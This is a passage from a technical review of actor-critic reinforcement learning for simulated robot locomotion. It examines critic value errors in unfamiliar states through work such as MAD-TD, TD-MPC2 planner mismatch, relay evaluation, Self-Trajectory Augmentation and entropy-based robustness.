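Voelcker and colleagues' remedy is to give the critic estimated outcomes for the actions that the buffer lacks. Their method, MAD-TD, trains a model that predicts the reward and next state for any action. In about 5% of each batch, it replaces a stored transition as follows:

$$(s,a,r,s') \;\longrightarrow\; (s,\pi(s),\hat r,\hat s').$$

In a batch of 512, about 26 transitions keep their real state but take their action from the current policy, and the model predicts the rest of the transition. The critic trains on these with its usual bootstrapped target. By default, the actor and critic update eight times per environment step. The model and the state encoder update only once per step, which made training more stable.

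The model can also be wrong about unfamiliar actions, but its errors don't depend on the actor's search for actions that the critic overrates. Voelcker and colleagues also argue that early in training, a slightly wrong target from the model does less harm than a diverging value. They expect a benefit later too, because new policies may rarely return to old states, as is the case with buffer-only states.

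In a repeat of the dog experiment with one update per step, the generated data closed the gap between the loss for the current policy's actions and the loss for held-out recorded actions. The early overestimation disappeared on all the dog and humanoid tasks. As the update-to-data ratio increased, returns on the dog tasks rose or stayed about the same with generated data, but stagnated or fell without it. Once the critic was more accurate, however, extra updates helped little except on running, the hardest dog task. On the hard tasks, MAD-TD performed about as well as or better than two strong alternatives, without the periodic network resets that one of them relied on.

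Several further tests show what the remedy depends on:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random actions in the generated data | Returns fell almost to those without generated data |
| Smaller model | Returns fell steadily, though a model with 64 hidden units still gave some benefit |
| Moderately more generated data | Little further gain, except on some humanoid tasks |
| Mostly generated data | Returns fell, probably because the agent exploited the model's errors |

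The first result matters most for the explanation because random actions add as many generated transitions but don't show what happens when the current policy acts. Voelcker and colleagues also tested SynthER, a method that generates additional transitions resembling those in the buffer. It failed to learn most of the hard tasks, and its values quickly diverged on those tasks. The two methods differ in other ways, but this result also suggests that more data alone is not enough.

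The baseline without generated data still used the model to learn features, so the comparison isolates the effect of the generated transitions on the critic. However, those transitions all start from stored states. Voelcker and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer's states still differ from those the current policy visits. This mismatch caused no serious failures on their tasks, but it might on others. The predicted next state can lie slightly outside the buffer, but MAD-TD trains the critic on only one step from each stored state, so it can't train the critic on what follows a posture that no earlier policy reached.

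### When a planner collects the data

A larger mismatch arises when the policy that the critic evaluates doesn't choose the agent's actions, as in TD-MPC2, a method for controlling complex simulated robots. At each step, a planner samples many sequences of three actions, uses a learned model to predict their rewards, and adds the critic's estimate for the final state. It then shifts its sampling towards the best sequences and repeats the process several times, and the agent takes the first action of the resulting plan. These actions fill the buffer, from which the critic and a separate policy learn through SAC-style updates. The critic therefore estimates the return of a policy that mostly just supplies candidate actions to the planner.

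Lin and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the policy's average discounted return over 100 episodes, using three training runs per task. The estimates were too high on all four tasks.

| Task | Action dimensions | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

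The percentages are so large partly because the policy performs badly. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) measured average scores on the running task of 136 for TD-MPC2 with its planner and 8 for the policy alone. A critic that predicted the planner's score would therefore overestimate the policy's score by 1,600%. The comparison is only rough because the scores come from separate training runs and are undiscounted.

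Good planning in familiar states can leave errors in the critic uncorrected when they only matter from unfamiliar states. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of six states, two of them final. The critic overrates the worse final state. From the left side of the graph, a planner that looks one step ahead finds the better reward and always avoids the overrated state, so the critic's estimate of that state never changes. From the right side, the planner follows the wrong estimate and gets a poor reward. An agent that acted on the critic's values without planning would have visited the overrated state and corrected the mistake.

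Lin and colleagues also argue that these errors accumulate, widening the gap between planner and policy and leaving the policy's states even less represented in the buffer. They support this with an upper bound on the difference in performance. With three planning steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the previous difference by about 66, so it grows quickly. A growing upper bound is compatible with accumulation but doesn't prove it. A two-million-step training run on the humanoid running task provides better evidence. With one planning step, the value error grew almost linearly. With three, it grew faster at first and then slowed.

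The planner can still perform well when the critic is wrong, because it replaces the first few steps of the estimate with predicted rewards. According to the same theory, three-step planning is about a third as sensitive to critic errors as a policy that acts directly on the critic's values. This helps explain why TD-MPC2 succeeds on some tasks even though its critic overestimates values.

To reduce the mismatch, Lin and colleagues keep the policy close to the planner. With each stored transition they save the planner's action distribution $\mu$, and add a term to the policy's loss:

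$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\;a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - Q(s,a) - \beta\log\mu(a|s)\big].$$

The last term penalises actions that the planner was unlikely to take. The critic's loss doesn't change, but its targets now use actions closer to those in the data. The penalty starts only after the estimated values pass a threshold, because applying it from the beginning sometimes hindered learning. On a humanoid running task, it was inactive for about the first 100,000 steps.

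Estimated values then came much closer to actual returns on all four tasks. Average performance more than doubled across 14 locomotion tasks for the humanoid with hands. The average gain was small across seven other dog and humanoid tasks, where performance clearly improved on three dog tasks and was similar on the humanoid ones.

In two of the tasks, a much weaker constraint worked about as well, and so did a policy that only imitated the planner and ignored the critic. Most of the benefit in those tasks therefore seems to come from choosing actions that the data cover, not from the balance between the critic and the constraint. Choosing such actions makes the policy easier to evaluate, but the critic still doesn't learn the outcomes of actions that the planner avoids.

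Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states both contribute to these value errors. The test episodes start in familiar states, but the policy may take actions the planner would avoid and then reach states the planner rarely visits. Errors at these later state-action pairs add to the error at the start.

### Dream-MPC and the values of a stronger policy

Spieler and Behnke applied the same kind of test to three training runs on Dog Run, a task in which the simulated dog has to run. TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training, though by less than in Lin and colleagues' tests, and underestimated them at the end. They conclude that systematic overestimation alone may not explain the errors. BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns to imitate the planner, had smaller value errors.

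In another experiment, TD-MPC2 was trained without the planner, so its policy collected its own data. The critic's estimates were close to the policy's actual returns, but those returns were poor, perhaps because the agent had never reached the states and actions that bring high rewards.

To examine this, they let BMPC's much stronger policy act and compared its returns with the estimates of each critic:

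- BMPC's own critic gave slightly high estimates, but was quite accurate in episodes with high returns.
- The critic of TD-MPC2 trained without planning gave estimates that were much too low, and almost the same for every episode.
- The critic of TD-MPC2 trained with its usual planner also gave low estimates, but the errors were much smaller. It was fairly accurate in episodes with low returns.

Spieler and Behnke conclude that the critic trained without planning had no training data from the behaviour that leads to high returns, and that the planner's exploration partly corrected this. The planner tries many random action sequences as well as those from the policy, so it can find good regions that the critic undervalues.

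Of the tests so far in this section, this one comes closest to measuring values in unseen good states, but it doesn't measure calibration. TD-MPC2's critic estimates the return of TD-MPC2's policy, not of BMPC's. In other tests on Dog Run, BMPC's policy scored 670 without a planner, while the policy of TD-MPC2 trained with its planner scored 89. Even a perfect critic for TD-MPC2's policy should predict far less than the return of BMPC's policy, because its estimates are for following TD-MPC2's policy after the first action. Measuring the critic's calibration in those states would require resetting the simulator to them and running TD-MPC2's policy from there.

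Spieler and Behnke also found that, for BMPC on Dog Run, episodes with larger absolute errors in the critic's values tended to have lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.74 for the policy alone, −0.66 with the usual planner and −0.59 with Dream-MPC's planner, which improves a few action sequences by following the model's gradients. The weaker correlations may mean that planning compensates for some of the critic's errors.

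But the correlation doesn't show that value errors cause bad episodes. Suppose ten of every eleven episodes return 65 and the other returns 10. The average is 60, so a critic that always estimates 60 is perfectly calibrated. Its error is 5 in the good episodes and 50 in the bad one, so the bad episode has the largest error only because its return is far from the average.

### When the error is upward and when it is downward

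*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* explains why actor updates tend to favour overestimation. Start from one policy and take a small step in either of two ways. Let $\pi_{\text{approx}}$ be the result of following the learned critic, and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ the result of following the true values. The learned critic prefers the first policy and the true values prefer the second. If the learned critic's average estimate for $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is not too low, then

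$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{approx}})] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{true}})] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}})] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}})].$$

The learned critic therefore overestimates the value of the policy that training produces, or at best estimates it correctly. The middle inequality is the assumption, so the argument does not apply to a critic that already underestimates.

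The size and direction of the critic's bias depend on how widely the actor searches for actions with high estimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 100, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. If the actor finds the action with the highest estimate, that estimate averages about 107.7. Taking the smaller of two independent estimates for each action lowers this average to about 103.4, which is still too high. But if the actor chooses an action without regard to the estimates, the smaller of the two averages about 97.2, which is too low.

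Voelcker and colleagues found some evidence that critics contain errors an actor could exploit. On the humanoid tasks, they searched for the small changes to the policy's action that most changed the critic's estimate. The estimate changed more without model-generated data, throughout training on the running task and in the middle of training on the standing and walking tasks. This test measures the critic's sensitivity and doesn't show whether its estimates are too high, but sharp peaks in those estimates give the actor more false improvements to follow.

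Corrective feedback limits overestimation in states that the current policy visits, because the agent tries the actions that the critic overrates and learns from the results. Overestimation is more likely in states that appear only in the replay buffer, where the actor can keep moving towards an overrated action without the agent ever taking it. Values in these states can also stay too low if the critic learned them from an older policy's poor results.

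Underestimation is more likely in good regions that the agent never reaches. MAD-TD, for example, initializes its critic to predict zero everywhere. In a task with no negative rewards and no entropy bonus, zero is the lowest possible value, so every rewarding region starts out undervalued and may stay that way if the policy avoids it. Estimates can also lag behind a policy that is improving quickly. This might explain TD-MPC2's late underestimation on Dog Run, although Spieler and Behnke didn't test that explanation.

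The critic's estimate for an unseen state depends heavily on which familiar states it resembles. Another humanoid's posture may look enough like normal running for the critic to give it a high value, even though the current policy would fall from it. The estimate would then be too high even if the actor had not searched for actions the critic rates highly. If the posture looked more like the beginning of a fall, the critic might give it a low value even when the policy could recover.

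## Starting trained agents from unfamiliar states

The most direct way to test how an agent performs in unfamiliar states is to start it in them. Lan and colleagues do this with *relay evaluation*, in which a trained agent takes over partway through another trained agent's run.

### Relay evaluation

Some postures end in a fall whatever the robot does, so random starting postures would make a poor test. Lan and colleagues use only *controllable* states, from which at least one policy can still earn a high return. They take these from the best runs of independently trained agents, which they call *strangers*:

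1. The stranger runs 200 episodes, and the researchers keep the 100 with the highest returns.
2. They sample five states from each of these episodes, all at least 500 steps before the end.
3. They start the test agent in each of these states.
4. The test agent fails if the simulator ends the run within 500 steps, which normally means that the robot has fallen.

Lan and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four simulated robots, 160 agents in total. Besides SAC and TD3, they used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an on-policy method that trains on data from its current policy and then discards them. The fourth algorithm was a version of PPO designed to withstand altered observations. They left out the cheetah because its simulator doesn't stop when the robot falls over.

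The table shows how often agents failed after taking over from other agents trained with the same algorithm. The figures in brackets are the other agents' own failure rates from the same states.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.92%) | 60.5% (0.62%) | 81.6% (3.91%) |
| Walker | 26.9% (0.78%) | 36.9% (0.31%) | 70.1% (0.00%) |
| Hopper | 32.6% (0.37%) | 19.8% (0.53%) | 56.5% (0.85%) |
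| Ant | 2.70% (0.63%) | 10.0% (1.11%) | 3.52% (1.03%) |

The low rates in brackets show that a suitable policy could continue from these states. The ant has four legs and rarely falls, so most agents did well with it. Results on the humanoid varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points for SAC. Failure rates also depended on the type of stranger. SAC humanoids failed in 33.6% of states from TD3 agents, but in 83.8% of states from the PPO agents designed to withstand altered observations.

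A strict definition of falling doesn't explain these rates. Lan and colleagues also let SAC humanoids continue after the simulator would normally have stopped them. SAC agents normally earned about 2,828 points in 500 steps, but 30.6% of runs started from other SAC agents' states earned fewer than 500 points. Raising the threshold to 1,500 points increased this share only to 32.5%, so most of the robots that fell never recovered.

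Lan and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the states visited by six humanoid agents, two each from SAC, TD3 and PPO. Each agent's states formed a cluster that barely overlapped with the others. The map covers only the trained agents' final behaviour, so it can't show whether a test agent's replay buffer held similar postures from earlier policies.

### A calibration check from the published averages

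For SAC, Lan and colleagues report the critic's average estimate at takeover and the average reward over the next 500 steps. Only the estimate is discounted, but readers who know the discount factor and the reward scale can convert the reward total.

Lan and colleagues followed OpenAI's published SAC program. Its code, *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.sac.sac*, has a default discount factor of 0.99 and a fixed temperature of 0.2, and it doesn't rescale rewards. The calculations below assume that Lan and colleagues kept these defaults. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation lists a reward of 5 per step for staying upright, plus a reward for forward speed and small penalties for effort and contact forces. It describes a later version of the task, but the SAC agents earned about 5.5 per step, which is consistent with those rewards.

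From the SAC strangers' states where they succeeded, SAC humanoids earned an average of 2,733 points over 500 steps, or 5.47 per step. If they earned this evenly, the discounted sum is

$$5.47 \times \frac{1-0.99^{500}}{1-0.99} \approx 543.$$

The critic's average estimate was 305. The timing of the rewards can't explain much of this gap. If the agents had earned only the 5 points for staying upright on each step before the last and all their other rewards on the last step, the sum would still be about 498.

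The next table repeats the calculation for three robots. The discounted sums are calculated from the published averages; Lan and colleagues did not measure them. For an agent's own states, the reward is half its average return over a normal 1,000-step episode.

| Robot | Starting states | Reward over 500 steps | Discounted reward (calculated) | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Own | 2,825 | 561 | 590 |
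| Humanoid | Stranger's, agent succeeded | 2,733 | 543 | 305 |
| Humanoid | Stranger's, agent failed | 319 | 63 to 243 | 103 |
| Walker | Own | 2,859 | 568 | 522 |
| Walker | Stranger's, agent succeeded | 2,834 | 563 | 394 |
| Walker | Stranger's, agent failed | 386 | 77 to 281 | 298 |
| Hopper | Own | 1,831 | 364 | 363 |
| Hopper | Stranger's, agent succeeded | 1,872 | 372 | 355 |
| Hopper | Stranger's, agent failed | 1,032 | 205 to 351 | 337 |

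The failed runs have a range of possible discounted sums because the averages don't show when each robot fell. The sum is highest if every run lasted equally long, and lowest if a few lasted almost 500 steps while the rest ended immediately. Both limits assume that the robots earned the same reward per step as in successful runs.

Separating states by outcome can make a good critic look wrong, because a correct average estimate is too low for the successes and too high for the failures. Combining both groups, weighted by the failure rate, avoids this problem. The combined estimate is below the discounted reward for both the humanoid (about 228, compared with 361 to 429) and the walker (368, compared with 432 to 487). The hopper's estimate of 349 is within its reward range of 317 to 365, so this check shows no clear error.

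The calculation leaves out the entropy bonus, which can be negative, so a correct estimate could be lower than the discounted reward. But the bonus is unlikely to explain the humanoid result, because agents that succeed move the robot into their own usual posture, and their entropy afterwards should be similar to that in their own runs. The critic's estimate is 285 lower at the takeover states than at the agent's own states, while the discounted reward is only 18 lower.

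Comparing different kinds of stranger also suggests that the humanoid critic underestimates good states its policy doesn't normally visit. The size of the error depends on which kind of agent the states came from. When SAC humanoids succeeded, they earned between 2,733 and 2,758 points whichever algorithm had trained the stranger, but the critic's average estimates were 305 for states from SAC agents, 270 for PPO, 261 for TD3 and 140 for PPO agents designed to withstand altered observations.

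This check is still approximate, partly because the agents acted without the randomness that the critic's estimates assume. A precise measurement would use the procedure in the previous section.

### How well low values predict failure

The critic's average estimate was lower for states where the agent failed than for states where it succeeded, across all three robots and all four kinds of stranger. The estimates therefore contained some information about which states were dangerous, even where they were too low overall.

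A fixed warning threshold would work poorly, though. On the humanoid, the estimate averaged 145 when the agent failed from TD3 states and 140 when it succeeded from states of the PPO agents designed to withstand altered observations. On the hopper, estimates for SAC states averaged 337 for failures and 355 for successes, with standard deviations of 47 and 29, so many individual states in the two groups must have had similar estimates.

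### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

Although the critic's estimates are unreliable as absolute values, they can help identify states where the agent needs practice. *Self-Trajectory Augmentation* (STA), Lan and colleagues' remedy, restarts the agent in promising states from its own earlier runs and uses the critic to choose among them:

1. The program scores every state by the sum of the next 50 rewards. If the score is among the top 75% from the latest round of training, the program saves the state. Looking only 50 steps ahead keeps a good state from losing its place because the agent tried a bad action much later.
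2. About 10% of new episodes start normally and run for up to 1,000 steps. The other 90% start from a saved state and run for up to 100 steps.
3. To choose a saved state, the program first excludes those whose scores are too low by current standards. It compares each score with the highest threshold so far, divided by a ratio of 1.0 for the humanoid and 1.6 for the walker and hopper. If that threshold is 280, a ratio of 1.6 admits states with scores of at least 175.
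4. It draws five of the remaining states at random and starts from the one with the lowest critic estimate, $Q(s,\pi(s))$.
5. It adds the new transitions to the replay buffer, and SAC trains as usual.

If no episode ends early, 900 of every 1,900 steps come from restarts, which is nearly half of the agent's new experience. These steps add outcomes of the current policy's actions in old states to the buffer, so corrective feedback can work there. The actor is trained the same way as before, but the values it uses are now based on these new outcomes.

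Lan and colleagues compared STA with restarting the agent from states visited by 16 other SAC agents trained beforehand. The table shows failure rates in relay evaluation.

| Robot and strangers | Plain SAC | States from 16 pretrained agents | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.77% |
| Humanoid, PPO designed for altered observations | 83.8% | 58.1% | 25.2% |
| Walker, SAC | 26.9% | 5.38% | 7.33% |
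| Hopper, SAC | 32.6% | 2.59% | 9.80% |

STA used the same three million environment steps as plain SAC, while the pretrained-agent method needed about 17 times as many in total. From normal starting positions, STA's average returns were about the same as SAC's or slightly higher. On the humanoid, STA averaged 5,899, compared with 5,650 for SAC.

The number of pretrained agents made a large difference. On the humanoid, restarting from the states of one agent gave a failure rate of 55.7%, higher than plain SAC's. The rate fell to 24.0% with four agents and 11.4% with eight, but didn't improve further with sixteen. Lan and colleagues suggest that one agent's runs led to overfitting, and that even sixteen didn't cover all the ways of running. The hopper has only one leg and probably fewer styles of movement, which may be why this method beat STA there.

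Using the critic to choose states also reduced failures. When STA chose a saved state at random, the humanoid failed in 19.7% of the SAC strangers' states. Choosing the lower-valued of two states reduced this to 8.52%, and choosing the lowest of five gave the 5.77% in the table. The choice depends only on the order of the estimates, so it can still yield useful states when the critic undervalues all unfamiliar ones. The method helped less on the hopper, where familiar and unfamiliar states had similar estimates.

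Lan and colleagues also trained SAC with a buffer large enough to keep all three million transitions, but this did not produce the same benefit. When started from SAC strangers' states, these agents failed 34.1% of the time on the humanoid and 41.3% on the walker, compared with 38.0% and 26.9% with the normal buffer. With standard deviations of 10 percentage points or more, neither difference is clear. Discarding old data is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, and the new outcomes from restarts appear to matter more.

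STA agents still ran in one preferred posture and moved the robot into it after taking over. On a map, their saved states did not cover many of the strangers' states, so Lan and colleagues attribute the improvement to better generalisation. They didn't report whether STA made the critic's estimates more accurate. Restarts train both the actor and the critic, so the improvement could come mainly from the actor. Lan and colleagues also reported the effect of different ratios on the same relay tests they used for the main comparison, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. On the humanoid and the walker, every ratio they tried gave a much lower failure rate than plain SAC, but on the hopper some ratios gave only a slightly lower one.

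STA needs an environment that can return to a saved state. This is easy in most simulators, but an engineer can't put a physical robot back in the middle of a stride with every joint moving at its original speed.

### Training from wider starting positions

A simpler remedy is to vary the starting position throughout training. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested this with TD3 on four simulated robots, using ten seeds per experiment. They drew each joint's starting angle from a fraction $\kappa$ of its full range, with all angles starting at zero when $\kappa = 0$. They compared agents trained only on the standard narrow range with agents trained on the same range used in the test.

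| Robot and test range | Trained on narrow range | Trained on test range |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, $\kappa = 1$ | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| Cheetah, $\kappa = 1$ | 2,118 | 2,002 |
| Hopper, $\kappa = 0.3$ | 761 | 1,358 |
| Walker, $\kappa = 0.3$ | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 199 | 1,793 |

Training from a wider range of starting states helped every robot except the cheetah. Reda and colleagues explain that the cheetah and the ant are stable after dropping to the ground, so they quickly reach similar positions from many different starts. Yet the ant still benefited from wider training, earning only about half as much reward without it.

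Wide starting ranges also made learning slower. When the training and test ranges matched, the walker's return fell from 2,459 at $\kappa = 0$ to 585 at $\kappa = 1$. Part of this drop may occur because some random joint angles put the walker in postures it can't control. The figures also don't include a widely trained agent's return from the usual starting position, which would better measure how much performance it loses.

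The timing of added variation may also matter. In simulated hand-manipulation experiments, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (2016) reports that noise in the starting state severely slowed progress if it was present from the first iteration. Adding the noise after ten iterations, when the controller had partly learned the task, made the controller much more robust. STA also introduces variation gradually, because the agent has to reach a state before it can restart there.

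Varied starts help simple policies as well as deep networks. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found that simple policies, including linear ones, could match more complex networks on standard tasks. They warn that the usual training and testing conditions produce policies suited to a narrow set of paths. Policies trained from more varied starts recovered from large disturbances during a run. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that training on more random starts improved performance on tests that scaled the starting state outside the training range.

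### Replay, the actor and the critic as possible causes

Relay evaluation shows that SAC policies often fail in unfamiliar states, but it does not show that training on old data causes the failures. PPO keeps no long-term replay buffer, yet it failed far more often than SAC on three of the four robots. The comparison is uneven because PPO trained for one million steps and SAC for three million, and the two used different programs. Still, it shows that an agent can fail in unfamiliar states without having learned from a large store of old data.

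TD3 is a closer comparison to SAC because it also uses a replay buffer and trained for the same number of steps. But TD3 failed more often than SAC on every robot except the hopper when agents took over from others trained with the same algorithm. All these agents collect their own data, and each policy settles into a small set of successful movements. A replay buffer may even help by keeping some older states in training.

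The actor, rather than the critic, may also cause an agent to fail from an unfamiliar state. The critic underestimates the value of states reached by other agents, but this doesn't show that the critic causes the failure, because it may still rank the actions in those states correctly.

A researcher could separate these causes by resetting the simulator to a state where the agent failed. She would try many first actions, let the current policy continue after each, and compare the returns with the critic's ranking. If the critic ranked a good action highest but the policy chose a bad one, the error is in the actor. If the critic ranked the bad action highest, its values could have trained the actor to choose it. If every first action led to a fall, she would have to repeat the test at later states, because the policy's later mistakes could hide the value of a good first action. The published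 averages don't include this comparison, so the share of relay failures caused by the critic is unknown.

### What the entropy bonus can protect against

SAC's objective may also make policies more robust. SAC had the lowest failure rate in 14 of the 16 combinations of robot and stranger type that Lan and colleagues tested. They think the entropy bonus probably helped by encouraging exploration, but they didn't vary its size to test this.

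Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give theoretical support for the idea. They consider an adversary that sees the policy and then changes the rewards or the environment's behaviour by a limited amount.

A single choice between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1 shows how the argument works for rewards. Let $u(a)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action $a$, and let the budget be $\log\sum_a \exp(u(a)) \le \epsilon$. The adversary does the most damage by cutting the rewards of the policy's likeliest actions, which gives a worst-case average reward of

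$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \epsilon.$$

Apart from the constant $\epsilon$, this is the maximum-entropy objective with a temperature of 1. With $\epsilon = \log 2$, the smallest budget that allows the adversary to leave both rewards unchanged, a policy that always takes the better action has a worst case of $2 - 0.69 = 1.31$. The maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73% of the time, and its worst case is 1.62. It earns less under the original rewards, 1.73 instead of 2, but the adversary gains less from targeting a single action.

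Eysenbach and Levine's first theorem extends this result to tasks with many steps. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proved a kind of converse. For any set of possible rewards, there is a reward function whose maximum-entropy policy is the best choice against the whole set. The paper defines this function as the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

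The second theorem covers changes in the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state. A separate calculation shows that, for discrete actions, the adversary's budget is at least the episode length multiplied by the policy's average entropy. A more random policy therefore has a guarantee against larger changes. The adversary can spend this budget on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. However, the guarantee requires training on a modified reward:

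$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s'|s,a],$$

where $T$ is the episode length and the second term measures the randomness of the next state. The original reward must be positive. The policy also has no such guarantee for the reward on which it trained, only for the original reward $r$.

The theorem does not apply directly to relay evaluation because it assumes a fixed starting-state distribution, which relay evaluation changes. One could treat a takeover as a sudden change of state during an episode, but if takeovers always happened, the normal next state would become almost impossible, so the theorem's measure of change would be very large. The theorem also assumes that the next-state distribution has finite entropy, which excludes fully deterministic simulators with continuous states. Finally, it concerns the true maximum-entropy objective, whereas SAC's actor is trained on the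 critic's estimates. A badly wrong critic can therefore lead to a fragile policy even if the ideal policy would be robust.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments show that the entropy bonus can help in practice. They compared SAC with TD3 on two simulated robot-arm tasks, pushing a puck to a goal and pressing a button. SAC learned several ways of doing each task and performed better with a new obstacle or a moved button. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the hole positions where each policy did worst. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, but neither policy could handle larger shifts. On a benchmark that changed the robots' masses, maximum-entropy training with a large temperature was at least competitive with two methods designed for robustness.

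In the experiment closest to relay evaluation, they moved the puck after 20 steps. Policies trained at every temperature did well when the puck wasn't moved, but only the one trained at the highest temperature coped with large movements. A standard SAC setting may therefore protect much less against such disturbances. At the default temperature of 0.2, the entropy bonus was probably small compared with the humanoid's reward of 5 per step for staying upright. Relay evaluation also used each policy's single best action, so the agents couldn't benefit from random variation when they took over.

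### Altered observations are a different test

An agent that tolerates sensor errors can still fail when it starts from a posture that another agent reached. In tests with altered observations, the researcher slightly changes the numbers the policy receives but does not move the robot's body, so the correct action stays the same. In relay evaluation, the observations are accurate but the posture is unfamiliar, so the agent may need to do something it has never practised.

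Lan and colleagues' results support this distinction. On the humanoid, PPO agents trained to withstand altered observations failed in 77.0% of states reached by other agents trained the same way, and in 63.2% to 67.5% of states reached by agents trained with the other algorithms. Ordinary PPO agents failed more often, in 78.4% to 92.9% of states. The training also reduced failures on the hopper but slightly increased them on the walker.

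### Physical robots and recent tests

Evidence from physical robots is limited and doesn't isolate the critic's effect. In a 2019 study by Haarnoja and colleagues, a real four-legged robot learned to walk, and Eysenbach and Levine cite this study as evidence that maximum-entropy policies tend to withstand disturbances. That supports the entropy bonus, but walking over changed ground differs from taking over from another controller mid-movement.

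Engineers could do relay evaluation on a physical robot without resetting it. They could let one controller run the robot, switch to another mid-stride, and use a harness to catch the robot if it fell. They could also train this way, by letting an older version of the policy act before the current one takes over. This would reach some of the states that STA restores in a simulator, but it would take extra robot time and couldn't reproduce a state exactly.

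*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) compares two robot policies, one improved by reinforcement learning from a single demonstration and the other trained on 50 human demonstrations. They succeeded about equally often in familiar conditions, but the second did much better as positions shifted further. The first policy covered only a narrow region around its initial demonstration. The paper suggests that the human demonstrations covered more states and contained more useful patterns of movement than the robot's own data. This comparison doesn't measure value errors, but it agrees with the simulated results on varied starting states.

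In *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained SAC-based controllers to manage 12 simulated transit lines at normal passenger demand, then tested them at up to 50 times that demand. A package of six changes to training accounted for most of the improvement over an earlier method, while the best design for the policy's output layers varied between tests. The package included critic targets based on the lowest of several estimates and a lower limit on the entropy temperature, but the researchers didn't isolate the effect of either. Because higher demand changes conditions throughout the run, the controllers had to do more than recover from an unfamiliar start.

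## Trials of more cautious and better regularised critics

SAC is already pessimistic in one way, because it uses the smaller of two critics' estimates. Later methods lower the estimates in other ways, restrict how the critic's network can change, or alter its targets. Most add no outcomes to the replay buffer, so they change the critic's estimates in rarely visited states without adding evidence about the true values.

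### The minimum of two critics

Ciosek, Vuong and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, rewrite the minimum as the critics' average minus half the gap between them:

$$\min(Q_1,Q_2) = \mu_Q - \sigma_Q, \qquad \mu_Q = \tfrac12(Q_1+Q_2), \qquad \sigma_Q = \tfrac12|Q_1-Q_2|.$$

SAC uses the lower of its two critics' estimates, so for estimates of 400 and 410 it uses 400, which is 5 below their average. If the critics have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower estimate is on average $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, below the average of the two. This gap is about 1.1 in a familiar state with $\sigma = 2$ and 11.3 in a rarely visited state with $\sigma = 20$. The policy therefore tends to avoid actions that lead to the rarely visited state.

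However, two critics trained on the same data are unlikely to have independent errors. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the average shift is only $-\sigma\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$, which is $-0.18\sigma$ at $\rho = 0.9$. Taking the minimum does not remove error that both critics share. If both overestimate a state's value by 50, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, the smaller estimate is still about 47 too high on average.

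Bootstrapping repeats the subtraction at every step. If $\sigma$ were 1 everywhere and the policy chose actions independently of the errors, the critics' estimates would end up about 56 too low at $\gamma = 0.99$. The actor favours overestimated actions, which pushes the estimates up.

The TD3 paper compares the critic's estimates with simulated returns, which gives evidence about calibration, but not specifically in rarely visited states. Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates may also contribute to SAC's low estimates in the relay tests, but those tests didn't isolate its effect.

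### Larger ensembles

Randomised Ensembled Double Q-learning (REDQ), a method from 2021, usually trains ten critics and makes twenty updates per environment step. Each target uses the smaller of the estimates from two randomly chosen critics, and the actor learns from the average of all ten.

Taking the minimum of only two critics keeps the pessimism moderate. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the minimum of two estimates is too low by $0.56\sigma$ on average, compared with $1.54\sigma$ for the minimum of ten. Averaging all ten critics for the actor also reduces the independent error to about $0.32\sigma$, which leaves fewer falsely high peaks for the actor to find, but it doesn't remove errors that all ten share.

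REDQ's developers compared value estimates with simulated returns and found that REDQ's errors were smaller and varied less than SAC's at the same update-to-data ratio. They took the state-action pairs from the current policy's runs, so this is evidence about calibration in states that policy visits often.

### Pessimism based on randomness

Disagreement between critics is meant to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing data and shrinks as data accumulate. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) instead bases pessimism on *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness in outcomes that remains however much data the agent collects.

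The method, STAC, has a single critic that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for its own one-step target. The target is

$$y = r + \gamma\big[\mu(s',a') - \beta\,\sigma(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big],$$

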